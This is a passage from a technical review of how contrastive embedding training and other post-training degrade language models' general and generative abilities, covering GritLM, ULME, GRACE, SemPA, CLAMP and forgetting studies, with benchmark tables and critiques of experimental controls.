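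There is also some evidence of such a conflict in how generation training affects embeddings. *Think Then Embed* (2025) added a text-generation loss to the contrastive training of a 2-billion-parameter model for images and text. The model's embedding scores fell below those from purely contrastive training, and partly recovered as the weight on the contrastive loss increased. The paper conjectures that the two losses pull the weights in different directions. The conflict can't be severe in every setup, since *ULME* (2026) reports one model that beats specialized embedding models and matches a generation-only finetune on MMLU and GSM8K.

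### Models trained on the contrastive loss alone

The most direct evidence comes from models trained contrastively with nothing added to preserve their ability to write. Researchers have mostly built these models as baselines for testing their own gentler methods.

Sun and colleagues finetuned four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on about 1.5 million examples. The contrastive baseline learned its new task, with Qwen3-4B's average MTEB score rising from 45.5 to 54.3. But all four models' scores fell to exactly zero on MMLU, GSM8K, BBH, HumanEval and a set of trivia questions.

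A later pair of baselines did much better. In *SemPA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) contrastively trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on sentences that were each matched with one that follows from it and one that contradicts it. They placed each sentence in a prompt that asks for its meaning in one word, and used the state at the last token as the embedding. Llama 3 8B lost only 2.3 points on MMLU, but 46 on GSM8K.

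Two older experiments had already measured the problem. *CLAMP* (Teterwak, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained Vicuna-13B, a chat model based on Llama 2, to match captions with images, using LoRA on its attention layers. In 2024 Muennighoff and colleagues trained an embedding-only version of Mistral 7B to compare with their GritLM model. They removed its language-modeling head during training and put it back for the tests.

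| Baseline | Starting model | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | DROP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 69.45 → 0.0 | 75.96 → 0.0 | 35.01 → 0.0 | – | 68.90 → 0.0 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 14.74 → 0.0 | 16.75 → 0.0 | 9.72 → 0.0 | – | 38.41 → 0.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 64.96 → 62.68 | 55.80 → 9.86 | – | 58.99 → 25.02 | – |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 45.91 → 46.12 | 14.03 → 3.79 | – | 40.23 → 15.92 | – |
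| Muennighoff and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 60.1 → 23.5 | 44.5 → 1.0 | 55.6 → 0.0 | – | 30.5 → 0.0 |
| Teterwak and colleagues | Vicuna-13B | 55.74 → 34.91 | – | 38.42 → 32.11 | 27.73 → 24.93 | – |

Every model in the table got worse at something, but their MMLU results range from no loss to a score of zero.

### How scoring changes the picture

Sun and colleagues marked MMLU by exact match, and the GRACE baselines scored exactly zero. Guessing would score far higher, so the baselines must have stopped giving answers that the marking program could match. On FEVER, which tests whether a model can judge if claims are true and was measured by accuracy, all four baselines scored between 50% and 51%, about what guessing between two labels would give. After contrastive training, Qwen3-4B averaged 8.51 over six tests, and all of that came from FEVER.

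This marking gave low scores even to undamaged models. Llama 3.2 3B scored 14.74% on MMLU before any contrastive training, well below chance, so it must have lost marks for the form of its answers. The fall from 69.45% to zero on Qwen3-4B is good evidence that the model could no longer answer in a usable form, but it doesn't measure how much the model still knew.

The embedding-only Mistral may have been in much the same condition. It scored 23.5% on MMLU, but 1.0% on GSM8K and zero on BBH and HumanEval. If the MMLU test always picked one of the four letters, whatever the model produced, the gap between 23.5% here and zero in GRACE is due to the scoring method rather than a difference between the models. Muennighoff and colleagues describe the result as around random performance.

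Chen and colleagues' result is of a different kind, because their Llama 3 8B scored 62.68%, far above chance, and still ranked the right option first on most questions. It kept 94% of its MMLU score after correction for guessing. Llama 2 7B gained 0.21 points, which is well within sampling error.

The same two models did badly on tests that required them to write an answer. Llama 3 8B lost between 2.3 and 3.8 points on the three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, a sentence-completion test called HellaSwag, and TruthfulQA), but it lost 46 and 34 points on GSM8K and DROP, where it had to write the answer. This difference within one model is the best evidence that contrastive training can damage writing more than knowledge.

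This evidence isn't conclusive, because GSM8K and DROP also require more reasoning than most multiple-choice questions. Small errors also accumulate over long answers. If each token had a 2% chance of containing an error that ruined the solution, only 13% of 100-token solutions would be free of such errors, while a test that needs a single prediction would lose only 2% of its answers. The 82% relative drop on GSM8K could therefore come from fairly slight damage to next-token prediction.

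CLAMP shows nearly the reverse pattern. Vicuna lost 37% of its raw MMLU score, or about two thirds after correction for guessing, but only 10% of its DROP score. Asked how Anne Frank's diary was discovered, the finetuned model still produced a fluent paragraph, which Teterwak and colleagues offer as an example of retained ability. But the paragraph says that the family went into hiding in 1944 instead of 1942, and that an office employee found the diary behind a false wall. The original Vicuna might have made the same mistakes, so this one answer is weak evidence that finetuning caused a loss of knowledge. The benchmark scores do show that contrastive finetuning does not always preserve knowledge while damaging writing.

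### Attention, adapters and data

Scoring cannot explain why one model kept nearly all its MMLU ability while another fell to chance level. The experiments differ in several other ways, any of which might explain the gap.

Muennighoff and colleagues changed the embedding-only Mistral's architecture as well as its objective. They replaced the usual causal attention, which draws only on earlier tokens, with bidirectional attention, which also draws on later ones. This raised the embedding score in their tests from 60.0, for the causal version with weighted averaging, to 61.8. But a model generating text has no later tokens to draw on, so the training conditions no longer match those of generation.

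They also tried a milder form of this change on a model trained only to generate. Its average score was 50.7 with bidirectional attention over the instruction and causal attention over the response, compared with 55.2 with fully causal attention. Changing the attention can therefore lower performance even when the training objective is still next-token prediction.

But a model can collapse even if it keeps causal attention. Muennighoff and colleagues also tested SGPT, an older embedding model that keeps it, and SGPT scored 0% on both BBH and their version of HumanEval. Its base model, GPT-J, scored 30.2% and 9.8%. SGPT's MMLU score is uninformative because GPT-J was already close to chance on that benchmark.

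LoRA is a plausible reason why CLAMP kept some of its ability, since the LoRA corrections applied only to the attention layers. Teterwak and colleagues suggest switching the corrections off when a user wants the best possible writing, but this also removes the new embedding ability. With the corrections on, CLAMP's MMLU score still fell by 21 points.

The results do not follow the amount of training data. Vicuna saw 480 million image-text examples in CLAMP's training, while the embedding-only Mistral saw about 2.6 million pairs (1,253 steps with batches of 2,048). Vicuna had almost 190 times as many examples but ended with the higher MMLU score. More training may still do more damage within a single setup, but we can't tell from these comparisons, because the model, the kind of data and the trained weights all differ.

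Another difference is where the embedding comes from. Mistral's averaged the states of all the input tokens, so the loss acted directly on the states the head normally reads. SemPA used a single state, taken where the model was prompted for a word that sums up the sentence. Even before finetuning, passing such an embedding through the head tends to produce words from the sentence, so the new task stays fairly close to ordinary prediction. CLAMP added 24 learned tokens at the end of the text and built the embedding from their states alone. Under causal attention, these tokens can't affect the states of the words before them, so the damage must have come through the LoRA corrections that all tokens share.

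Averaging over every token plausibly does the most harm, and using a separate position does less. The results in the table fit this idea, but they come from a handful of experiments that were not designed to test it. Embedding models that use only the last token can also lose their ability to write.

### How the writing breaks down

Liu and colleagues looked at what such models produce. They asked the original Qwen2-VL-2B, which accepts images as well as text, and two embedding models from the same family, GME and VLM2Vec-V2, to describe the same five pictures. GME takes its embedding from a marker at the end of the input, and VLM2Vec-V2 from the last token.

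Shown two dogs playing in a field, the original model wrote several paragraphs about the animals, the dry grass and the wire fence. VLM2Vec-V2 repeated "Black dog" over and over. GME wrote a full sentence about a black labrador and a white German shepherd, then repeated it with small variations. For a marina, VLM2Vec-V2 began with the Chinese word for orange, then continued in English with a repetitive list of lifeboats and sailboats. For a shop called "adjectives", it started with a few characters in another script, roughly listed the lamps and flowers on display, and then kept repeating the shop's name.

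Most of these words are right. The models recognized the dogs and the boats, and VLM2Vec-V2 also read the shop's sign, but they couldn't turn what they recognized into a description or end their output. An exact-match test would give such output no credit, however much the model had recognized.

Contrastive training may train the last token's state to represent the gist of the whole input. The gist of the picture is still "black dog" after the model has written "black dog", so the head would keep choosing the same words. Liu and colleagues do not test this explanation. They suggest that compressing the input into a single vector changes the role of the last token's state, and that a purely contrastive loss may fail to preserve abilities from generative pretraining.

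Five pictures are weak evidence of how common the problem is, especially when they come from a paper presenting a competing method. GME and VLM2Vec-V2 are also finished models, each trained on its own data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the objective from that of other differences in how they were built. The examples are most useful for showing what a model's answers might look like when it scores zero on a test.

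### Whether the experiments isolate the objective

A controlled test would train two copies of one model on the same texts, one with the contrastive loss and the other with next-token prediction. Both would use the same learning rate, number of steps, attention mask and trainable weights. If only the contrastive copy lost general capability, the objective would be the cause.

Muennighoff and colleagues come fairly close to isolating the effect of the objective. They trained both an embedding-only and a generation-only version of Mistral. The embedding-only version scored 23.5% on MMLU, compared with 57.5% for the generation-only version and 60.1% for the original model. But the generation-only version was trained on instructions and answers, with batches of 256 and causal attention, whereas the embedding-only version was trained on queries and documents, with batches of 2,048 and bidirectional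 attention. The generation-only version was also trained to write answers, which helps on the tests. The 34-point gap between the two versions is substantial, but the objective is only one possible cause.

SemPA compares two objectives with fewer visible differences between the training runs. Both started from the same Llama 3 8B and used the same source of data, but the model scored 52.01% on GSM8K after preference-based training and 9.86% after contrastive training. That is quite strong evidence that the objective matters. But preference training scores whole written sentences and compares the model with its starting version, which gives it protection that plain finetuning lacks. Chen and colleagues also give LoRA settings and a learning rate of 0.0001 for the preference training but none for the contrastive baseline, and they do not report how good that baseline's embeddings were. If the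 baseline was trained much harder, that could explain some of the difference.

The evidence from GRACE has the same gap. Sun and colleagues used a very small learning rate, 0.000001, for their own method, but do not give a separate rate for the contrastive baseline or say whether it used LoRA. Their result is consistent across four models from two families, so it is unlikely to be an accident, but it would be just as consistent if one overly aggressive setting had ruined all four.

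CLAMP has no counterpart trained with a language-modeling loss. It trained Vicuna with a contrastive loss and a second loss for matching another model's similarities, on short captions quite unlike Vicuna's usual text. Ordinary next-token training on hundreds of millions of these captions might also have lowered MMLU. The rotation argument also needs adjusting for CLAMP, because the image encoder was fixed and rotating only the text embeddings would change the loss. The text states could still rotate without changing the loss, because the trainable layer that combined them could undo the rotation before the comparison with the images.

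These experiments show that contrastive finetuning, as people have practised it, can leave a model unable to write usable answers, with either causal or bidirectional attention. The rotation example gives a reason to expect the objective itself to cause damage. It remains uncertain how much of the measured damage the objective causes, because no run in the table has a matched control that differs only in the loss. Repeating the contrastive training at several learning rates and testing the model at intervals would both help. Muennighoff and colleagues note that the contrastive loss falls extremely quickly at the start of their joint training, so a model might gain most of its embedding ability long before the end of a run, and perhaps before most of the harm occurs.

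## Training an embedding model that can still generate

The contrastive loss doesn't train a model to predict the next token, so the obvious remedy is to add a second loss that does. Researchers have also used the similarity between embeddings as a reward for the text the model generates, replaced the contrastive loss with preference training, and put the embedding ability into extra weights that a user can switch off. All these approaches can improve a model's embeddings while keeping most of its general capability, but they differ in embedding quality and in the resources they require.

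### Adding a language-modeling loss

Muennighoff and colleagues added such a loss in 2024 to train GritLM, the counterpart of their embedding-only Mistral 7B. Every training step uses two batches of different data. The model processes the embedding batch as the embedding-only version does, with bidirectional attention. In the generation batch, it reads instructions with ordinary causal attention, and the language-modeling head predicts the tokens of the answer. The training program computes a contrastive loss on the first batch and a next-token loss on the second, then adds them:

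L = λ_emb L_emb + λ_gen L_gen

The weights λ set how much each loss counts. Both losses train the same network, which learns to distinguish the two tasks by the format of the input.

The second term deals with the problem in the rotation example. A rotation without a matching change in the head would sharply raise the next-token loss, and later training steps would push the weights back.

GritLM trained for the same number of steps as the embedding-only and generation-only versions.

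| Model | MTEB | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untuned | 40.5 | 60.1 | 44.5 | 55.6 | 30.5 |
| Embedding-only | 66.8 | 23.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Generation-only | 41.2 | 57.5 | 52.0 | 55.4 | 34.5 |
| GritLM | 66.8 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 54.8 | 32.8 |

GritLM matched the embedding-only model on embeddings and came close to or beat the generation-only model on the general tests. It scored 2.5 points below untuned Mistral on MMLU, but the generation-only model lost 2.6 points without any contrastive training. The instruction data or the training settings therefore explain the loss better than the contrastive objective does. The 1.7-point gap on HumanEval is about three programs.

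Muennighoff and colleagues then finetuned GritLM further on preference data, with no embedding data. Its MTEB average fell only from 66.8 to 66.7, and the average for a larger version, built on Mixtral 8x7B, fell from 65.7 to 65.2. A model can evidently keep most of its embedding ability through some further training on generation alone.

The method of averaging the generation loss also affects answer length. The model tends to write longer answers when every token counts equally, because long answers then dominate the loss, and shorter ones when every answer counts equally. Some tests of chat quality favor long answers, so this setting can change a score without any change in knowledge.

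### Reading the embedding from separate tokens

GritLM switches between two attention patterns. *ULME* describes a design that keeps causal attention throughout and reads the embedding from extra learned tokens, called slots. A training sequence consists of a question, four slots and an answer, in that order. The loss has three parts:

L = L_sem + L_gen + 0.3 L_pred

L_sem is an InfoNCE loss that makes the first slot's state similar to that of a slot placed after the matching document. L_gen is the usual next-token loss on the answer. L_pred is another contrastive loss, which moves the last slot's state toward the average of the answer's states and away from the averages for other answers in the batch. L_pred treats the answer's states as fixed, so it moves only the slot's state. Because the slots come before the answer, the model can embed a question without generating anything.

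The experiments covered eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each of the four middle columns in the table lists scores for the original model, a copy finetuned only to generate, and ULME, in that order. The last column gives ULME's score on a newer, 41-task version of MTEB. This score isn't comparable with GritLM's.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | HumanEval | MTEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
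| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.1 / 46.9 / 47.7 | 46.5 / 44.1 / 43.8 | 11.7 / 13.7 / 14.8 | 29.9 / 27.4 / 29.3 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.9 / 60.7 / 60.9 | 73.2 / 71.9 / 72.6 | 32.4 / 33.1 / 34.1 | 61.6 / 59.8 / 61.6 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 / 65.3 / 65.5 | 85.1 / 83.6 / 84.3 | 43.7 / 42.3 / 43.2 | 74.4 / 73.2 / 75.6 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2 / 74.4 / 74.3 | 91.1 / 90.7 / 91.4 | 55.2 / 53.8 / 56.1 | 82.9 / 82.9 / 83.5 | 63.3 |
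| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.3 / 47.1 / 47.1 | 45.5 / 49.6 / 45.4 | 26.8 / 25.1 / 25.3 | 20.1 / 21.3 / 23.8 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.7 / 63.0 / 63.5 | 76.0 / 74.2 / 75.3 | 39.3 / 38.6 / 39.6 | 54.9 / 53.7 / 56.1 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.8 / 72.2 / 72.6 | 87.9 / 82.4 / 86.3 | 52.9 / 51.3 / 53.3 | 68.3 / 66.5 / 69.5 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.8 / 75.1 / 75.1 | 91.2 / 78.6 / 89.5 | 61.8 / 60.2 / 61.9 | 71.3 / 67.7 / 72.6 | 66.0 |

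ULME's MMLU score stayed within 0.6 points of the original model's at every model size tested. The largest drop on any of the four tests was 2.7 points, on GSM8K for the smallest model, which could be sampling error.

ULME also beat the generation-only copy in most cells, but this comparison is less reliable than the one with the original model. The two runs are supposed to differ only in their objective, yet the listed settings give each processor eight generation examples per step for ULME and one for the copy. Over 3,000 steps on eight processors, that comes to 192,000 examples for ULME and 24,000 for the copy. Noisy training on very small batches might explain why the generation-only Qwen3-8B fell from 91.2% to 78.6% on GSM8K.

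ULME's developers also ran tests with one loss switched off at a time. With all three losses, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.5% on MMLU and 90.0% on GSM8K. Without the generation loss, it scored 61.8% and 74.2%, even though it still processed the same answers, which L_pred needs. Without the contrastive loss on documents, it scored 76.6% and 90.1%. The other settings stayed the same, so this is closer to a controlled test of how the objective affects forgetting than any of the contrastive baselines.

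The damage was also much milder than in those baselines. Even without a generation loss, the model solved almost three quarters of the GSM8K problems. Reading the embedding from separate tokens may have helped, and so may the fairly low learning rate of 0.00001. However, these are single runs, and the full model's scores here don't match its scores in the table (74.3% and 91.4%), so the training or testing must have differed in some way.

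Preliminary checks found that ULME had also become worse at multi-turn conversations, at strict output formats such as JSON, and at following some instructions. None of the four benchmarks measures these abilities directly, and ULME's generation data consisted of reasoning problems, which do little to preserve them.

Other recent models show similar results, though the evidence is narrower. *GEM* (2026) reports that a unified model built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct improved from 76.9% to 82.1% on GSM8K and from 43.3% to 48.0% on ARC-Challenge. These gains suggest the training did more than preserve old abilities, so they could hide some forgetting. Liu and colleagues gave their embedding model several learned tokens and a matching task formatted as a chat. It described their five test pictures almost as fluently as the original Qwen2-VL-2B.

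### When joint training lowers embedding scores

Adding a generation loss did not lower GritLM's MTEB score, but it did lower embedding scores in *Think Then Embed*. That paper used MMEB, a set of 36 tasks that involve matching images and text. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 58.9 after purely contrastive training and 52.3 after training with both losses at equal weight. Multiplying the contrastive loss by 10 raised the score to 54.7, and multiplying it by 100 raised it to 56.2, still 2.7 points below purely contrastive training. The experiment measured only the embeddings, so it doesn't show how well joint training preserved the model's general capability.

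GritLM averages the states of a whole text to produce the embedding, and computes its two losses on separate inputs. The jointly trained *Think Then Embed* model instead writes a reasoning trace first, and a small network turns the state of one token near the end into the embedding. The next-token loss applies to the same sequence, so that state may have to both summarize the whole input and predict the next token.

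Results from *ULME* suggest that using the same state for embedding and generation hurts performance. With the slots removed, the embedding came from the last token of the question, whose state is also used to predict the first token of the answer. The score on ten embedding tasks fell from 63.8 to 58.6, and MMLU fell from 76.5% to 74.5%. Adding back a single slot reversed most of both losses.

The training data may matter too. In *Think Then Embed*, a much larger model wrote the reasoning traces for training, but in use the small model relies on its own traces, which are probably worse. *Reasoning Guided Embeddings* (2025) describes a joint method that avoids this mismatch. During training, the model learns to predict a reference rationale and also writes its own, and the contrastive loss uses the embedding that follows its own rationale.

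The *Think Then Embed* model was also smaller than GritLM, and its training changed only a rank-16 LoRA correction, which leaves less capacity for learning two tasks. Because the two experiments differ in all these ways at once, we can't tell from them which difference matters most, but they show that adding a next-token loss can hurt performance.

It is also unclear whether a generation loss can improve embeddings. ULME's ten-task score fell from 63.8 to 61.0 without one, but that run still used L_pred, and L_pred's target depends on how well the model represents answers. A run with only the contrastive loss on documents would have answered the question for that design, but there was none.

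### Using similarity as a reward

Sun and colleagues apply the contrastive signal to the model's writing. In their method, GRACE, the model writes a rationale, a short analysis of the text it has to embed. It then reads the text and the rationale together, and the embedding is the average of the final states, excluding those for the instructions.

For each training example, the model writes one rationale for the query, one for a non-matching document, and several for the matching document. Each rationale *k* for the matching document produces its own embedding d_k and earns a reward:

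R_k = sim(q, d_k) − sim(q, d_wrong) + further terms

One further term rewards rationales that lead to similar embeddings of the same document. Another lowers the reward if the query resembles documents that belong to other queries. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each R_k to get an advantage A_k, and then minimizes

L = −Σ_k A_k log P(rationale *k* | document)

Suppose four rationales earn rewards of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The average is 0.3, so their advantages are 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.1. Training makes the first rationale more probable and the last two less probable. Similarity enters the loss only as a number that multiplies a log-probability, so every update depends on the language-modeling head. If a rotation of the final states ruined the model's writing, it would also disrupt training.

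In the published formulas, the similarity to wrong documents is the same for every rationale in a group, so it cancels out when the program subtracts the average. Only similarity to the query and consistency between rationales would affect the training. But Sun and colleagues found that the results depended strongly on the weight given to the hardest wrong documents, so their program may compute the reward differently from the formulas.

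GRACE preserved general capability almost completely. The four models' average scores on six general tests rose by 0.1 to 0.4 points, and changed by at most 0.3 points in a version trained without labelled pairs. Qwen3-4B went from 69.45% to 69.71% on MMLU and from 75.96% to 76.42% on GSM8K. Individual scores moved a little more. For example, Qwen2.5-3B lost 1.4 points on MMLU and gained 1.2 on GSM8K. Sun and colleagues credit the reward-based training, which has the model keep generating text. The very small learning rate and the use of the model's own text may also have helped.

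GRACE raised Qwen3-4B's MTEB average from 45.5 to 56.6, 2.3 points higher than contrastive training in the same study. Both methods scored well below GritLM, which reached 66.8 on an MTEB average over the same number of datasets. GritLM started from a larger model and used embedding batches 32 times as large, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of the methods, but the gap suggests that the contrastive baseline GRACE beat was fairly weak.

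### Preference training on paraphrases

SemPA, by Chen and colleagues, doesn't compare embeddings during training at all. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference-based finetuning that needs no separate model to score the answers. Each example has a request *x* to paraphrase a sentence, a good answer y⁺ and a bad answer y⁻. For "The hedgehog is asleep", the good answer might be "The animal is sleeping" and the bad one "The hedgehog is running away". With P for the current model's probabilities and P₀ for the original model's, the loss is

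L = −log σ( β [ log P(y⁺|x)/P₀(y⁺|x) − log P(y⁻|x)/P₀(y⁻|x) ] )

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly changes from the original model affect the loss. At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, the loss falls to 0.63.

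This formula has the same form as InfoNCE with a single wrong document, but it scores each answer by the change in its probability instead of by cosine similarity. The embeddings improved in the experiments, although the resemblance doesn't guarantee that. Chen and colleagues read the embedding from the prompt that asks for a sentence's meaning in one word. Across seven sets of sentence pairs, the average agreement with human similarity ratings rose from 71.9 to 78.1 for Llama 3 8B and from 70.0 to 77.7 for Llama 2 7B. Both models did best with 40,000 to 80,000 training examples, and more data made the embeddings slightly worse.

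General scores still fell, but less than with contrastive training. Llama 3 8B lost 0.25 points on MMLU and 3.79 on GSM8K, compared with 46 on GSM8K for the contrastive baseline. Llama 2 7B lost 2.35 points on GSM8K and 9.21 on DROP.

The average over the five general tests rose for both models, mainly because their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, rose by 9 to 11 points. Without TruthfulQA, Llama 2's average fell by 1.5 points. Chen and colleagues tested the embeddings only on sentence similarity, so it is also uncertain how well SemPA would work for document search.

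### Separate weights for embedding and writing

Teterwak and colleagues propose switching off CLAMP's LoRA corrections when the model is used for writing. This restores exactly the original Vicuna, so all of its capabilities are retained by construction, and the embedding training doesn't need to preserve them.

The same base model could be used with several such adapters. Teterwak and colleagues suggest swapping CLAMP's weights for those of LLaVA, an image-and-text chat model built on Vicuna, to generate captions and hold conversations. They tested only their own adapter and left combining these abilities in one set of weights to future work.

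*LLM2Vec-Gen* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha et al., 2026) freezes the whole model and trains only ten tokens appended to the question and two small networks that turn those tokens' final states into the embedding. The original model first writes answers to 160,000 questions, and a separate embedding model turns each answer into a vector. Training makes each question's embedding match its answer's vector. A second loss requires the frozen model to reconstruct its answer from the learned tokens, so that people can decode an embedding back into text. For a question about where polar bears live, the words closest to the embedding included "Arctic", "ice" and "snow".

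This procedure leaves the original weights unchanged, and the extra tokens are absent when the model generates text, so its output stays the same. With Qwen3-8B, the embeddings scored 61.9 on the newer MTEB, 3.8 points below an older method trained on labelled pairs. Freezing the weights may not be the main reason for the gap. When BehnamGhader and colleagues added LoRA to the 4-billion-parameter model, its score on ten tasks rose only from 67.9 to 68.3 with a rank of 8, and fell to 67.6 with a rank of 32.

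*Think Then Embed* also reports success with a frozen model. After joint training failed, the researchers finetuned the model to write reasoning traces, froze it, and trained an embedding head on top. The best head was a copy of the model's last eight layers, which scored 68.8 on MMEB, compared with 68.7 for a separately finetuned embedding model. Much simpler heads scored between 44 and 49. The frozen states evidently contain the information a good embedding needs, but extracting it takes a good deal of extra computation. The earlier finetuning on reasoning traces could still have caused forgetting, which freezing the model afterwards would not repair.

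### Training cost, speed and embedding quality

Joint training takes more computation because each step processes both an embedding batch and a generation batch. Muennighoff and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, since finetuning takes little computation compared with pretraining. But their computing power was limited, so they cut the embedding batch for the Mixtral version from 2,048 to 256. That model's MTEB average was 1.1 points lower than the smaller GritLM's, and they think the smaller batch is probably why.

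Once trained, a joint model can save time. Many question-answering systems search a collection for relevant documents and then give them to a language model to answer from. GritLM can do both jobs and reuse some of its computations, which made searching and answering over 60% faster for long documents. A model with a switchable adapter has different weights in each mode, so it generally has to process a document again before answering.

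GRACE is slow to produce each embedding, and Sun and colleagues found that most of the time goes to writing the rationale. At 256 tokens each, the rationales for a million documents would come to 256 million generated tokens. A search engine can generate those in advance, but it must also generate a rationale for each new query before it can return results. Training also made the rationales longer. The rationale for a web page about British prime ministers grew from 480 tokens to 1,051 after 1,000 steps, although Sun and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond about 256.

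The effect on embedding quality is harder to judge because most comparisons change more than one thing. *ULME* reports a 4.1-point lead over the best competing method on Qwen3-8B and attributes it to the training objective. But ULME trains on labelled pairs, while the competing method, from BehnamGhader and colleagues, uses none and scored 61.9. The older method that does use labelled pairs scored 65.7, which is 0.3 points below ULME.

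Dedicated embedding models can score considerably higher than ULME. *Gemini Embedding* (2025) reports 73.3 on the same English benchmark, 7.3 points above ULME's best. Its model started from Google's Gemini and was trained on different data, so the gap can't be attributed to ULME keeping the ability to write.

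## The case that ordinary post-training loses little

Post-training is the finetuning that turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, or adapts a finished model to a new field. Unlike contrastive finetuning, it usually trains the model on text throughout. An early experiment found that such training could wipe out most of a small model's measurable knowledge. Tests of released models show much smaller losses, at least on multiple-choice questions.

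### An early warning from small models

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models on five tasks in a row: simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing the question that a passage answers, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines under constraints such as a required keyword. Each stage used only the current task's data. The researchers mainly tested four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that had already received some instruction training.

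For a benchmark with an original score R_0 and a score R_m after task *m*, the measure of forgetting was the average relative drop over the five stages:

FG = (1/5) Σ_m (R_0 − R_m)/R_0

The table gives the scores at the start and the end, with FG in brackets.

| BLOOMZ parameters | MMLU | Reasoning | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2 → 23.8 (9.5%) | 47.4 → 42.0 (6.7%) | 36.8 → 27.3 (18.0%) |
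| 1.7 billion | 28.7 → 24.5 (10.7%) | 48.3 → 45.0 (6.5%) | 42.7 → 30.1 (24.3%) |
| 3 billion | 30.0 → 24.3 (14.6%) | 56.2 → 47.0 (11.1%) | 48.3 → 31.4 (27.6%) |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 (18.4%) | 59.2 → 49.2 (13.6%) | 48.8 → 33.1 (26.8%) |

Luo and colleagues were surprised that forgetting appears to grow with model size. They suggest that larger models lost more because they started with higher scores. Every model finished close to the 25% chance level on MMLU, but the largest started 8 points above chance and the smallest only 2.

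Reading comprehension is a better test of the trend, because the models still scored above chance after finetuning. Its questions also have four options, and after correction for guessing, the smallest model lost 81% of its original score and the largest lost 66%, so the trend with size reverses.

The model's earlier training also mattered. LLaMA 7B, a base model, fell from 37.3% to 24.1% on MMLU. Alpaca, which is LLaMA 7B after finetuning on 52,000 varied instructions, fell from 39.3% to 29.9%. On reading comprehension, LLaMA lost 13.7 points and Alpaca lost 6.9.

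These are real losses, but developers rarely train a model on five narrow tasks one after another. They more often mix many kinds of examples in one dataset.

### Counting the answers that change

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared about 30 post-trained models with the models they started from, using 12 benchmarks. They object to comparing average scores, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Instead, they count items that go from right to wrong as forgetting and items that go from wrong to right as gains.

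Some of these changes are only luck. Suppose each question has *m* options and the model gets a share *a* of them right. Harmon and colleagues make the same know-or-guess assumption as the usual correction for chance. A guess fails *m* − 1 times for every time it succeeds, so the share of items that the model got right by luck is

x = (1 − a)/(m − 1)

A lucky guess looks like forgetting if the model gets the same item wrong after training. If the two events are independent, the expected share of such items is

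F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(m − 1) × (1 − a_after)

The corrected figure is the observed share of lost items minus this amount, or zero if the result is negative. The correction for gains is the same, because swapping "before" and "after" doesn't change the product.

Take 1,000 four-option questions, of which a model gets 800 right before training and 700 after. It loses 130 items and gains 30. The chance term is 0.2/3 × 0.3 = 0.02, so corrected forgetting is 11% and corrected gains are 1%. Before training, the model knew 73% of the answers by this reckoning, so it lost about 15% of what it knew. (For a fall from 80% to 70% with no gains, Harmon and colleagues give corrected forgetting of about 6%, but their formula gives 8%.)

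The correction is probably too small. A hypothetical model scores 70% and learns and forgets nothing, but guesses afresh on each test. Lucky guesses make up 10% of its answers, and three quarters of them will be wrong the second time, so it appears to lose 7.5% of the items. The formula subtracts only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, because it applies the error rate for all questions to the ones the model guessed on. The remaining 4.5% would be wrongly counted as forgetting.

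Real models often repeat their guesses, which makes the error smaller. Training seems to have left INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, almost unchanged, so its loss of 1.3% of items and gain of 1.4% give a rough idea of the noise in a strong model. Weaker models guess more often, so their noise is probably greater.

### What released models lost

The finished models reasoned in writing and then gave a letter on the last line. The table shows corrected losses and gains as percentages of all items.

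| Kind of training | Models | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Instruction tuning of a code model | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 8.4–13.0 | 7.4–9.3 |
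| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ and three R1-Distill models, 7B to 32B | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Reasoning training of a mathematics model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Reasoning training of a chat model, much data | OpenThinker, 7B to 32B | 2.9–12.6 | 5.3–9.7 |
| Training on code reasoning, much data | Nemotron, 7B and 14B | 14.9–17.7 | 5.8–6.7 |
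| Training on mathematics, much data | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in the conference version, call forgetting moderate if it affects 10% to 20% of items. By that standard, most of these models forgot little. Larger models also tended to forget less. In the s1.1 series, for example, forgetting fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 3.9% at 32 billion.

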